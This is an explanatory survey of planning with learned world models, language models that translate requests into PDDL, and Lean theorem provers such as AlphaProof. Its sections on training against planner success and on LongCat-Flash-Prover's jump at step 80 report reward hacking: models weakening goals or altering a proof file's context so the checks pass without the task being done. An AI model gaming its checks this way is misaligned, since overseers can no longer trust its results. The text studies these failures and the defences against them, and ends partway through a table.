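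Much of the trouble on Wall comes from wrong labels in the training data. In the recorded images, the dot moves two units for each unit of action, but the positions stored with the images change by only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half of the true change in position, and the planner exploits this with actions that are too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake. After extra training on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell to 5% and success rose to 82%. With the same extra training on the original labels, success was only 42% on a sample of 50 problems.

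Bad data partly explains the results on Wall, which account for four of the seven high rates. The other three come from Cube and from Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, where CEM had a rate of 47%. The paper is also a new preprint, and all its tests took place in simulators.

### Two simple remedies

Since many of the bad plans on Wall use unusually large actions, one remedy is to keep every action within the range of the training data. Tian and colleagues found that this raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but the adversarial rate was still 37%. On Cube, it left the adversarial rate unchanged and lowered success slightly, from 64% to 61%. Only 3% of the actions on Cube were out of range to begin with, and the bad plans there came from combinations of ordinary actions.

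Another idea is to detect bad plans before executing them. Tian and colleagues tested several scores on problems that CEM had already solved once, measuring how often each score ranked a random good plan above a random bad one, where chance is 50%. The predicted cost reached 51% on Wall and 55% on Cube. The distance between the predicted final state and the nearest training example did no better than chance, because the search had produced a final state that looked normal. The best of the other scores, including two based on the actions, reached 63% on each task, far too low to rely on.

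### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues propose a remedy, the round-trip check, which compares a plan's actions with the movement that the world model predicts from them. A second, small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates which actions would lead from the first to the second. If the plan contains large actions but the predicted states show only a small movement, the prediction is faulty.

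These world models predict one state for every block of five actions, which limits what the second network can recover. Suppose a dot moves right by 2, 0, 1, 3 and 0 units. It ends up 6 units away, as it would after moves of 0, 3, 0, 1 and 2, so the states before and after the block show only the total. A network that had to predict each move could do little better than predict 1.2 five times, and its squared errors for the first sequence would add up to 6.8 even though nothing is wrong with that plan. The round-trip check therefore compares only the totals. If the plan's moves add up to 15 and the network recovers a total of 6, the mismatch is (15 − 6)² = 81.

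The planner adds the average mismatch *r* to the predicted cost *ĉ*:

adjusted cost = *ĉ* + β · (σ(*ĉ*) / σ(*r*)) · *r*

Here σ is the spread of a quantity among the plans in the current round, so the ratio puts the two terms on the same scale. β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a good one 0.3. If their scaled penalties are 0.5 and 0.1, the totals are 0.6 and 0.4, and the good plan ranks higher. The check only has to change the ranking within a round, so it can be useful even if it can't be used to identify a bad plan in isolation.

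The second network trains in 15 minutes or less, and the check adds 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time. The table shows results for single plans, without replanning. LeWM and JEPA-WM are two other published world models, and MPPI is a planner similar to CEM that takes a weighted average of the sampled plans instead of keeping only the best.

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
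|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
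| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

On Wall, the check nearly doubles CEM's success rate without anyone finding the wrong labels. It also beats stopping the search early, which would succeed 56% of the time even if the best round to stop at were known. An earlier method, ACID, uses the same basic idea but compares individual actions, and that version reached 64% on Wall.

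But the check lowered success in five of the six combinations with a low adversarial rate, in one case from 67% to 52%, so it makes sense to use it only where the rate is high. Measuring the rate takes a simulator. Tian and colleagues suggest about 50 problems with 30 rounds each, and those 1,500 executions would be impractical on a real arm because the table has to be reset each time.

The gain on Reacher was also small. The arm moves by turning forces at its joints, and the effects of five such forces don't simply add up. The check can also be exploited. When the search on Wall ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%.

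*Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) uses a related comparison for networks that generate a robot's actions and an imagined future together. A second network infers the robot's motion from the imagined future, and candidates score higher when their actions match the inferred motion. In both methods, agreement doesn't prove that the prediction is correct. If a model wrongly predicts that a wet glass will stay in the gripper, the arm's predicted motion may still match the plan perfectly.

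### When more search does help

In other experiments with similar models, more search improved the plans. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compared a small search, with 5 rounds of 64 plans, to the full search. On Wall, the success rate of a single plan rose from 16% to 65% with DINO-WM and from 27% to 74% with JEPA-WM. This doesn't contradict the decline after round 11, because comparing two search sizes can't show a peak between them. Zhang and Li also used a different copy of DINO-WM, trained by the JEPA-WM researchers.

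Their results do show that a high success rate is weak evidence that the model ranks plans well. In PointMaze, a maze task, they executed every plan from the last round of the search. After the small search with JEPA-WM, at least one of these plans worked in 90% of problems, but the top-ranked plan, the one with the lowest predicted cost, worked in only 56%. The full search found so many good plans that the top-ranked one succeeded about as often as one chosen at random (76% and 77% of the time).

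Even with accurate predictions, a planner can rank plans badly. When Zhang and Li replaced the predicted final state with the one the plan actually reached, the ranking became nearly perfect in PointMaze but barely improved in Push-T. The distance between image features is apparently a poor guide to how well a T-shaped block is lined up, so a perfect world model would not fix the ranking in Push-T.

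*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell in advance whether more search is likely to help. For a problem the planner failed to solve, the method computes the predicted cost of a known solution. If that is lower than the predicted cost of every plan the planner tried, the search missed a solution that would have scored better. If not, the model gave a failing plan a predicted cost at least as low as the solution's. In Push-T with DINO-WM, 29 of 34 failures were of the first kind, and a search four times as large raised the number of solved problems from 62 to 70 out of 96. In Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated arm, all 67 failures were of the second kind. The larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 problems, but the number solved fell from 45 to 43.

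Jia and colleagues classed 19 of 25 failures on Wall as missed solutions, although adversarial plans also occur there. Both can happen in one search if the planner drops a working plan for an overrated one and also misses a better plan that the model would have rated higher still. The kind of failure depends on the quality of the model as well as the task. When Jia and colleagues stored DINO-WM's predictor for Push-T with only 4 bits per number, the share of failures due to overrated plans rose from 22% to 91%.

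When the model is accurate enough, a long search may waste time. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) reports a planner for Push-T that reached 96% success with 8 rounds of search, the same as with 30. The number of rounds needed varied a good deal between models and tasks.

### Ensembles, demonstrations and replanning

The standard way to keep a planner from relying too heavily on its model is to train several models, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. The predictions tend to agree where training data are plentiful. For an unfamiliar action, one model might predict a movement of 2 cm, another 5 cm and a third 9 cm. The planner can use this disagreement as a measure of uncertainty and subtract it from the plan's score, so that it chooses an uncertain plan over a familiar one only if the predicted outcome is much better. Two reinforcement learning methods from 2020, MOReL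 and MOPO, use uncertainty penalties of this kind.

Tian and colleagues found that an ensemble of five predictors raised success on Wall from 39% to 61%, compared with 76% for the round-trip check. Wall may be an unfavourable test for ensembles, because models that learn from the same wrong labels can agree on the same wrong answer. An ensemble also has to predict every plan's outcome several times. This single comparison on one task doesn't show that ensembles are generally worse.

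A planner can also stay close to what people have already demonstrated. In Metaworld, Jia and colleagues looked up the 30 recorded movements whose start and end best matched the problem and executed their average, without using the world model. This solved 127 of 168 new problems, while using the model to choose among the same 30 movements solved at most 87. But averaging requires the hand's target position, and without it the method solved only 13. On Wall it solved 3 of 64 problems, because the recorded paths go through the door at different times and their average runs into the wall.

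Frequent replanning is the most common protection, and it is often effective. Zhou and colleagues found that it raised success on Wall from 74% to 96%. Zhang and Li found that it raised success in PointMaze from 77% to 91% with JEPA-WM and the full search, but made almost no difference in Push-T. Replanning can also make the round-trip check unnecessary. With replanning on Wall, Tian and colleagues measured 88% success without the check and 89% with it, although each of those searches stopped after 10 rounds, before the decline sets in. On Cube, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

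Replanning works only if the robot can recover from its last action. A dot on the wrong side of a wall can go back and look for the door, but if an arm has knocked a glass off the table, replanning can't undo that.

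## Language models that write the planner's problem description

People usually give conditions such as "don't take the truck over the bridge" in words. A photograph can show a robot where a cup should end up, but it can't express such a condition. A classical planner needs the problem written in PDDL, which few people can write, so a language model can translate their instructions. The planner's guarantee then covers the translated problem, which may differ from what the person asked for.

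### Dividing the work

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a system in which GPT-4 turns a request into a PDDL problem file. Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, then searches for a plan, and GPT-4 puts the plan into ordinary language. A person supplies one example of a request with its problem file. The person also supplies the domain file, so the language model doesn't decide what the actions do.

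The example was essential. Without it, GPT-4 made up a fact, `(empty)`, when describing a five-block puzzle, and left out that one block was on the table. None of its translations without an example led to a plan in seven domains with 20 tasks each. With an example, LLM+P found optimal plans for 95% of the tasks in Grippers (robots carrying objects between rooms), 90% in Blocksworld and 85% in Storage (moving crates with hoists). When GPT-4 was given an example plan and did the planning itself, at most half of its plans were valid in any of these three domains.

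Newer language models plan far better than GPT-4 did, but a classical planner can still guarantee the lowest-cost plan. Liu and colleagues asked a household robot to put a bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can. In GPT-4's own plan, the robot took the bottle to the pantry first and went back for the can, at a total cost of 31. In the classical planner's plan, the robot dealt with the can on the way, which reduced the cost to 22.

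Many similar systems have followed, in which language models write or refine the descriptions that standard planners use. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, 2025) surveys this work.

### One request, two translations

Suppose a dispatcher writes: "Take the parcel to the village. The bridge has reopened, but only for cars." The domain file is the one from the first section, where `open` means that a truck can use a road. A faithful translation, one that represents the task the dispatcher described, therefore still has no `open` fact for the bridge. A careless translation picks up "reopened" and loses "only for cars":

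```
; faithful
(road riverside village)

; drops the condition
(road riverside village) (open riverside village)
```

The two files are otherwise identical, including the goal `(at parcel1 village)`. The planner solves both.

| | Faithful file | File without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Load, drive to the farm, the mill and the village, unload | Load, drive to the riverside and the village, unload |
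| Number of actions | 5 | 4 |
| VAL's result with the same file | Valid | Valid |
| VAL's result with the other file | Valid | Fails at the second drive |

Other translation errors are easier to notice. If the language model had left out the `open` fact for the road to the farm, the planner would have found no plan, and this would have led someone to check the file. Most of LLM+P's failures were errors of this kind. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left out connections between tiles, and the planner solved none of the tasks. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that planner checks reliably expose missing objects, misused predicates and incomplete initial facts when these errors make a problem invalid or unsolvable.

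Errors that add options or remove requirements usually leave the problem solvable, so running the planner doesn't reveal them. These errors also seem to be common. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed the errors that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, made on large Blocksworld problems. Extra initial facts appeared in 64% of the files and missing goals in 57%, while missing initial facts appeared in 14% and extra goals in 21%.

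### How often translations are faithful

Researchers measure a translation's faithfulness by comparing it with a correct reference file. Different files can describe the same task, so a line-by-line comparison would be too strict. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) instead turns both files into graphs of objects and facts. It adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, then tests whether renaming the objects makes the graphs identical.

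In the delivery problem, this method would treat "the parcel is in the village" and "the parcel and the truck are in the village" as the same goal, because the only truck has to be in the village to unload the parcel and the one-way roads don't let it leave. "The truck is in the village" is a different goal, since the truck can drive there empty. Working out these implied facts efficiently takes a separate procedure for each domain, and Zuo and colleagues wrote procedures for three domains.

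In one evaluation, 96.1% of GPT-4o's problem files could be parsed and 94.4% could be solved, but only 24.8% were correct. The planner would therefore have solved the wrong problem in about seven cases out of ten.

The best models of 2026 do much better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave three models no examples and up to three attempts at each problem, with feedback after every failure. They accepted a file if it parsed, matched the domain file and led to a plan that passed VAL, and if a language model acting as a critic approved it. The table gives results on about 60 problems from Planetarium and 60 in PDDL 2.1, a version of the language with quantities and durations.

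| Model | Planetarium, accepted | Planetarium, equivalent to reference | PDDL 2.1, accepted | PDDL 2.1, matches reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 27% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% | 98% | 7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |

On Planetarium, the two larger models already scored 93% and 97% on their first attempt, so the feedback explains little of their success. The low figures in the last column are harder to interpret because no equivalence test was available for PDDL 2.1. A file had to match the reference exactly apart from object names, so a faithful file can fail. But some of the differences matter. Rosa and colleagues found files with a missing or wrong optimisation target, and a planner that minimises time when the dispatcher wanted to save fuel returns the wrong plan.

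Even the good results may overstate how well translation works in practice, because benchmark descriptions tend to match their PDDL files almost line by line. Jiang and colleagues point out that people describe large problems briefly. One sentence about how 10,000 blocks are stacked can stand for tens of thousands of lines of PDDL. In a domain about serving sandwiches, when the problems involved 300 children, Gemini 3 Flash translated 80% of such short descriptions correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash translated 90%. Neither model could complete the files for 1,000 children.

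Jiang and colleagues therefore had the models write a short Python program that generates the PDDL file. This way, the best models stayed accurate at every size in the main benchmark, which went up to 100 children. But a mistake in a program can affect more of the file. In the sandwich domain, all the errors they examined in Qwen's programs were in the loop that assigns children to places, where one wrong line can misplace many children.

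### Training on the planner's success

Correct PDDL files take a lot of work to write, so a way to train a translator without them would be useful. A planner can provide the reward automatically, giving 1 if it solves the problem in the file and 0 if it doesn't. Earlier sections described models trained similarly on VAL's results, but those models wrote plans for a fixed PDDL file. Here the model writes the file itself, so it can get the reward by making the problem easier.

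In the bridge example, both translations earn a reward of 1. Suppose that translations with the condition contain a mistake that stops the planner in four cases out of ten, while simpler translations that omit the condition fail in one out of ten. The average rewards are then 0.6 and 0.9, so training makes the unfaithful translations, which omit the condition, more common. In the extreme case, the model could write a goal that already holds at the start, and a plan with no actions would earn full reward. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task it was meant to measure.

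In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this without training on any human-written PDDL. Their system writes the domain file as well as the problem file, so it has even more freedom than LLM+P and could, for instance, drop the `open` precondition from the drive action. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, to play three roles that share about 95% of their parameters.

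The writer (the "Actor" in the paper) produces the first draft of both files. The judge gives this draft a score *s* between 0 and 1, and training pushes the score towards the planner's verdict. If the planner can't solve the draft, the editor revises it up to five times, using the planner's error messages. The rewards are

writer: *b*₀ + 0.3 · *s*

editor: *b*ₜ − 0.1 · *t*

where *b*₀ is 1 if the planner solves the first draft and 0 otherwise, *t* is the number of revisions, and *b*ₜ is the planner's verdict on the final version. If a draft with a score of 0.4 fails and the second revision succeeds, the writer's reward is 0.12 and the editor's is 0.8.

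The judge's score lets the writer learn from drafts that fail, since a nearly correct draft should score higher than a badly wrong one. The writer needs its own reward because, if only the final version were rewarded, a good draft and a bad one would earn the same reward if they were equally easy to repair.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four PlanBench domains: Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper. They measured faithfulness with an automatic checker with access to reference files, which played no part in training. A solved task counted as faithful only if the goal was equivalent to the reference goal, the objects and their types were preserved, and the actions worked the same way. The checker tested the actions partly by replaying the plan under the reference actions. Drift is the share of solved tasks that failed this check.

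| System | Solved | Solved faithfully | Drift among solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P with GPT-4o | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| LLM+P with Qwen2.5-7B, up to six attempts | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B revising from planner errors, untrained | 49.8% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o revising from planner errors, untrained | 54.3% | 43.0% | 20.8% |
| Training on planner success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
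| Training in three roles | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Training on planner success alone led to slightly more solved tasks than LLM+P with either model but, as expected, fewer faithful solutions. Weakened goals were the most common kind of drift, at 38% of the unfaithful files. With three roles, far fewer files were unfaithful, and 19% of those had weakened goals. Most of the remaining drift came from subtler errors in the actions.

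In the headline comparison, the trained system scored 70.8% and LLM+P scored 35.5%, even though the trained system used a weaker model (Qwen2.5-7B rather than GPT-4o). But LLM+P had no chance to revise its files. A fairer baseline is the untrained Qwen2.5-7B that revised its files using planner errors. Against it, the lead falls from 35 points to 21. LLM+P's results also depend heavily on the setup. It solved none of the Gripper tasks here, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 95% in their version of the domain, with a different model and different tasks.

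### Whether the judge can detect drift

The judge isn't trained to assess faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal judge would output the probability that the planner solves a file. Since the planner either solves a given file or doesn't, an ideal judge would give a score of 1 to every file the planner solves, including the one that sends the truck over the bridge.

The actual judge gave solved files an average score of 0.76 if they were faithful and 0.48 if they were not, while unsolved files averaged 0.19. In comparisons between one faithful and one unfaithful file, both solvable, the faithful file scored higher 89% of the time. A judge that predicted the planner's verdict perfectly would have scored both files the same, so this judge was useful because its predictions were imperfect. It sees the request as well as the files, so it may have picked up on features that unfaithful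 files share with files that fail, such as goals that don't fit the request. If so, more training could make the judge better at predicting the planner's verdict and worse at detecting unfaithful files.

A second theorem connects the judge's score to correctness, but it assumes that the planner's verdict and true correctness disagree in fewer than half of cases. The system trained on planner success alone easily meets this condition because it solved only 14% of tasks unfaithfully. A judge that copied the planner's verdict would also satisfy the theorem but would miss every unfaithful file.

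The experiments without the judge are also hard to reconcile. In one, drift rose to 33.3%, which suggests that the judge prevents most of it, but the system still solved 13% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks faithfully. In another, a system with only a writer and an editor solved none of them. Three separate models, one for each role, also solved none, which Zhang and colleagues take as support for their argument that shared parameters limit reward hacking. But a model that hacked the planner's reward would solve many tasks unfaithfully, so solving none looks more like a complete failure of training.

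### Checking a translation without a reference

All these measurements require a correct reference file, but a dispatcher who had one wouldn't need the request translated. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls the problem circular. The practical remedies all have to get some information about the request from another source.

The most direct remedy is to have someone who knows PDDL read the file. An expert would probably notice an `open` fact for the bridge in a file of ten lines, but not in one of ten thousand. A short program that generates the file, as in Jiang and colleagues' method, would be easier to review. Missing goals are harder to notice than wrong facts because the reviewer has to remember what should be there.

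A language model is a cheaper reviewer but not yet a reliable one. Rosa and colleagues' critic agreed with human judgement on 13 of 24 files. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. Wrong rejections can do damage because the translator then changes a correct file. In three AutoPlanBench domains, the repair loop reduced the share of GPT-4.1-mini's files that matched the reference from 67% to 57%.

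Back-translation turns the PDDL file into ordinary language for the dispatcher to read. A sentence such as "trucks can drive from the riverside to the village" would expose the error. LLM+P translates only the plan back, which helps here because the plan mentions the bridge, but a plan doesn't show which conditions are missing from the file. A language model doing the back-translation may hide the mistake, especially if it can see the original request. Fixed templates avoid this, and AutoPlanBench already has templates that turn each PDDL fact into a sentence. Rosa and colleagues used them to create their test descriptions. The result is accurate but long, and the dispatcher still has to read it carefully.

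Test cases are plans that the file should accept or reject. The dispatcher might supply the long route as a plan that must work, and VAL can check it. But the unfaithful file passes this test, because adding an open road doesn't invalidate any plan that avoids it. To expose a dropped condition, the dispatcher needs a plan that violates it, such as the route over the bridge, which VAL should reject. Writing such a test means anticipating the mistake, and a dispatcher who anticipates it could look for it in the file.

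Comparing several translations needs less foresight. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* suggests searching automatically for a case that satisfies one translation but not the other. For PDDL, a simpler but partial test is to solve each file and use VAL to check each plan against the other file. In the bridge example, the four-action plan fails against the faithful file. This shows that the translations differ, so the program can ask the dispatcher whether trucks may use the bridge. The test can miss a difference that affects neither plan.

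As with ensembles of world models, translations can all contain the same mistake, especially if they come from one model. Using different models helps, but they may still misinterpret an ambiguous request in the same way. Some systems therefore ask the user about ambiguous wording before translating, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that this reduces errors in meaning without eliminating them.

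## Theorem provers trained against a proof checker

Mathematicians who use proof checkers have the same problem as the dispatcher, because someone first has to translate their theorem into a formal language. After that, the checker can verify proofs exactly and quickly, so a learning system can practise on millions of theorems without anyone checking its proofs by hand.

### How Lean checks a proof

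Most recent provers use Lean, the language in which LeanPlan proved its heuristics admissible. Here is a small theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line states that for any two propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, so is "Q and P". Each later line is a tactic, a small program that changes what remains to be proved.

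| Tactic | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|
| `intro P Q h` | Prove "Q and P", given the assumption *h* that "P and Q" holds |
| `constructor` | Prove Q and, separately, prove P |
| `exact h.2` | Prove P |
| `exact h.1` | Nothing |

Lean uses these tactics to build a proof term, a complete record of the argument. Here the term is `fun P Q h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, which takes the two halves of *h* and returns them in reverse order. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that the term proves the statement. Tactics can be long, complicated programs that contain mistakes, but these do no harm if the kernel checks the result. Users therefore have to trust only the kernel and a few axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof), three of which are standard.

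Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof. A file containing it compiles with a warning, so people can outline an argument and fill in the gaps later.

Finding a proof is a planning problem in which each state is the set of remaining goals, the actions are tactics, and the search ends when no goals remain. Unlike the truck, a prover has infinitely many possible actions, because a tactic can contain any formula. For example, a proof that there are infinitely many primes can begin by naming the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, and a search that never tries this number has to find a different proof.

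### AlphaProof's search

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies the AlphaZero method to Lean. Its network takes the current goals as input and has two outputs: a policy that writes tactics as text, and a value function that estimates how many more tactics the proof needs.

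Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal, only the longest branch counts. The proof above has four tactics but a return of −3, because each branch, counted from the start of the proof, consists of `intro`, `constructor` and one `exact`. Counting only the longest branch is less natural than adding up the branches, but it encourages the program to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

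The search uses the PUCT formula from the Go programs, with

Q = 0.99^(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the estimated number of tactics still needed. If one option seems to need 3 tactics and another 30, their Q values are 0.98 and 0.75, and the search leans towards the first. After a split it uses 1 − Q instead, so it leans towards the harder part. Proving the easy part first would be a waste of effort if the hard part turned out to be impossible.

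A Go program can list every legal move, but AlphaProof can search only among tactics that its network has written. It samples six for each new state. The search then raises the network's probabilities to the power 1/200, a setting listed in Hubert and colleagues' supplement, so a tactic to which the network gives 100 times the probability of another gets only 2% more weight. The network therefore influences the search mainly by determining which tactics enter it. A state gets six more only after about 2,150 visits, so AlphaProof may never find a proof if the network doesn't produce the right step early.

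A bad network can therefore slow the search or miss a proof, but it can't get an invalid proof accepted. AlphaProof runs the standard version of Lean on a file with the full statement and the finished proof, and another command confirms that the proof relies only on the three standard axioms. This final check matters because AlphaProof's search software uses temporary placeholders, for instance to set one goal aside while it works on another.

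### Eighty million practice problems

A prover needs a supply of theorems to practise on, unlike a Go program, which can start every game from the same empty board. People have written far too few theorems in Lean, so DeepMind fine-tuned a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to translate problems from ordinary language. The model produced some 80 million formal versions of about a million problems.

The translator's training began with about 2,500 problems that experts had formalised by hand. To get more examples, the researchers had the model translate problems for which they already had a correct translation. They kept each new translation that a quick run of AlphaProof could prove equivalent to the correct one, and built up a set of about 70,000 examples. This test could accept a translation about something else entirely if AlphaProof could prove both statements outright, because any two true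 statements are logically equivalent. That should rarely happen when the problems are hard and AlphaProof has little computation to use.

This training signal is safer than rewarding a translator whenever a planner solves its file, because making a problem easier doesn't bring the translation closer to the correct version. Still, when the translator produced one translation for each of 50 olympiad problems, experts judged only 60% correct. The figure was 81% in algebra but 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements.

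Wrong translations do less damage in this training loop than they would in the dispatcher's office. Lean can check a proof of whatever the file states, so even a distorted problem provides practice. Many distorted statements are false, which is one reason AlphaProof spends half of its attempts trying to disprove a statement. It never returns to a statement it has disproved, and it rarely returns to one that it proves every time. It gives the highest priority to new problems and to those it solves only some of the time. The allowance for an attempt starts at 250 simulations and grows by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000.

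Before this loop began, the network had learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 steps in Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs. The loop is a form of expert iteration. The network learns from the steps of its own successful proofs and disproofs, and the program discards failed attempts. Human-written steps make up one-tenth of the training data in the loop. The loop took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the translation took another 100,000.

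As in Go, the network learned much of what the search had found. By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with far more search.

### Training on variants of one problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can keep training to solve that one problem, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems. For example, a variant of a theorem about all whole numbers might cover only even numbers. Gemini then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, repeating this for up to 15 rounds until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these variants and the original problem. Lean checks every proof, so a badly chosen variant wastes time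 but can't train the network on an invalid step.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved with different amounts of computation per problem. The miniF2F benchmark consists of school competition problems, and PutnamBench consists of problems from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. The olympiad set has 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

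| Method | Computation per problem | miniF2F | Past olympiads | PutnamBench (held-out part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Hubert and colleagues say that training on variants often solves problems that more search alone would not. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the training also used far more computation. The long search used 360 times as much computation as the short one and gained 10.5 points on the olympiad problems. The longest training used another 1,000 times as much as the long search and gained 14.6 points. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore added about four points with search and about five with training. If the gains from search were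 about to level off, training on variants was clearly the better use of the computation, but only a search that also used 500 TPU-days could show whether they were.

AlphaProof's success rate also varied widely by subject. With the most computation, it solved 76% of the olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had fewer good practice problems there.

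### Four problems at the 2024 olympiad

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. DeepMind had stopped AlphaProof's main training before the problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One of the two combinatorics problems was so hard to state formally that the experts tried and failed to do it on the first day.

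Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that...". For each of them, Gemini guessed 500 answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each guess. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. An unreliable guesser is useful here because a wrong guess has no valid proof and so wastes only time.

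AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 after training for two to three days on variants of each one. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Only five human contestants had solved Problem 6. With AlphaGeometry 2's solution to Problem 4, the combined score was 28 out of 42, in the silver-medal range and one point short of gold. The programs had much more time than human contestants, who get nine hours in total. People also helped translate the problems, though in a side experiment the automatic translator correctly stated all three that AlphaProof solved.

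### Provers in 2026

Before the 2024 olympiad, the best published result on miniF2F was about 43%. The benchmark is now nearly useless for comparing the strongest provers. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an open model from the Chinese company Meituan and compares it with other provers. The table shows results from March 2026, with the number of attempts per problem in brackets where the developers disclosed it.

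| Prover | Open model? | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | Yes | 92.6% (1,024) | 13.0% (184) |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | Yes | 97.1% (72) | 41.5% (118) |
| Seed-Prover | No | 99.6% | 50.4% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | No | Not reported | 87.9% |

An attempt in one system can take much more computation than in another, so the numbers in brackets are only a rough guide. The Meituan researchers also replaced some official problem statements that they judged to be wrong with their own model's translations, so their results aren't for exactly the same problems as the others.

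AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time, while LongCat-Flash-Prover writes whole files. LongCat-Flash-Prover's results depend heavily on how it uses Lean. With a budget of 32 attempts, it solved 4.9% of PutnamBench when it wrote complete proofs without feedback, and 10.4% when it could use Lean's error messages to try again. It reached 28.9% by first writing a sketch, in which the main proof relies on several smaller theorems whose proofs are left as placeholders, and then proving these one by one. The kernel can check the main argument before the smaller theorems are proved, so errors in the outline show up early.

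Lean's messages can also provide a more detailed training signal, much as VAL's reports did for PDDL plans. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) divided failed proofs at the first error. If the third of five tactics fails, the first two get a better score than the last three. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised one small prover's result on miniF2F from 56.7% to 59.2% but made no real difference on a harder benchmark, ProofNet. The modest gain makes sense because Lean confirms only that an early step was legal, and a legal step may make no progress toward a proof, just as language models produced PDDL plans that went in circles.

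### A sudden jump at step 80

While the Meituan researchers were training LongCat-Flash-Prover by reinforcement learning, its success rate on the training problems jumped around step 80. The model had learned ways to pass the tests without proving the theorems.

Their reward required that the file compile in Lean without errors or placeholders and that the statement of the target theorem stay unchanged. The model could edit everything else in the file, which is useful because a long proof often needs its own definitions and smaller theorems. But this also allowed the model to change the setting in which Lean read the theorem. In the delivery example, this would be like letting a language model edit the PDDL file before VAL checks its plan. The model could leave the goal unchanged but add an `open` fact for the bridge.

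A trick that exploits a loophole in the tests can spread very quickly in training, because it may work on nearly all the problems, while a real proof idea helps with a few. The trick is therefore rewarded far more often, and training reinforces it each time.

The researchers wrote a third test, which analyses the structure of the whole file and rejects forbidden changes. They then restarted training from step 80 with this test added to the reward. To measure the effect, they had both versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training problems. Each row of the table adds a test to those above it.

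| Tests passed | Step 100, old reward | Step 96, repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
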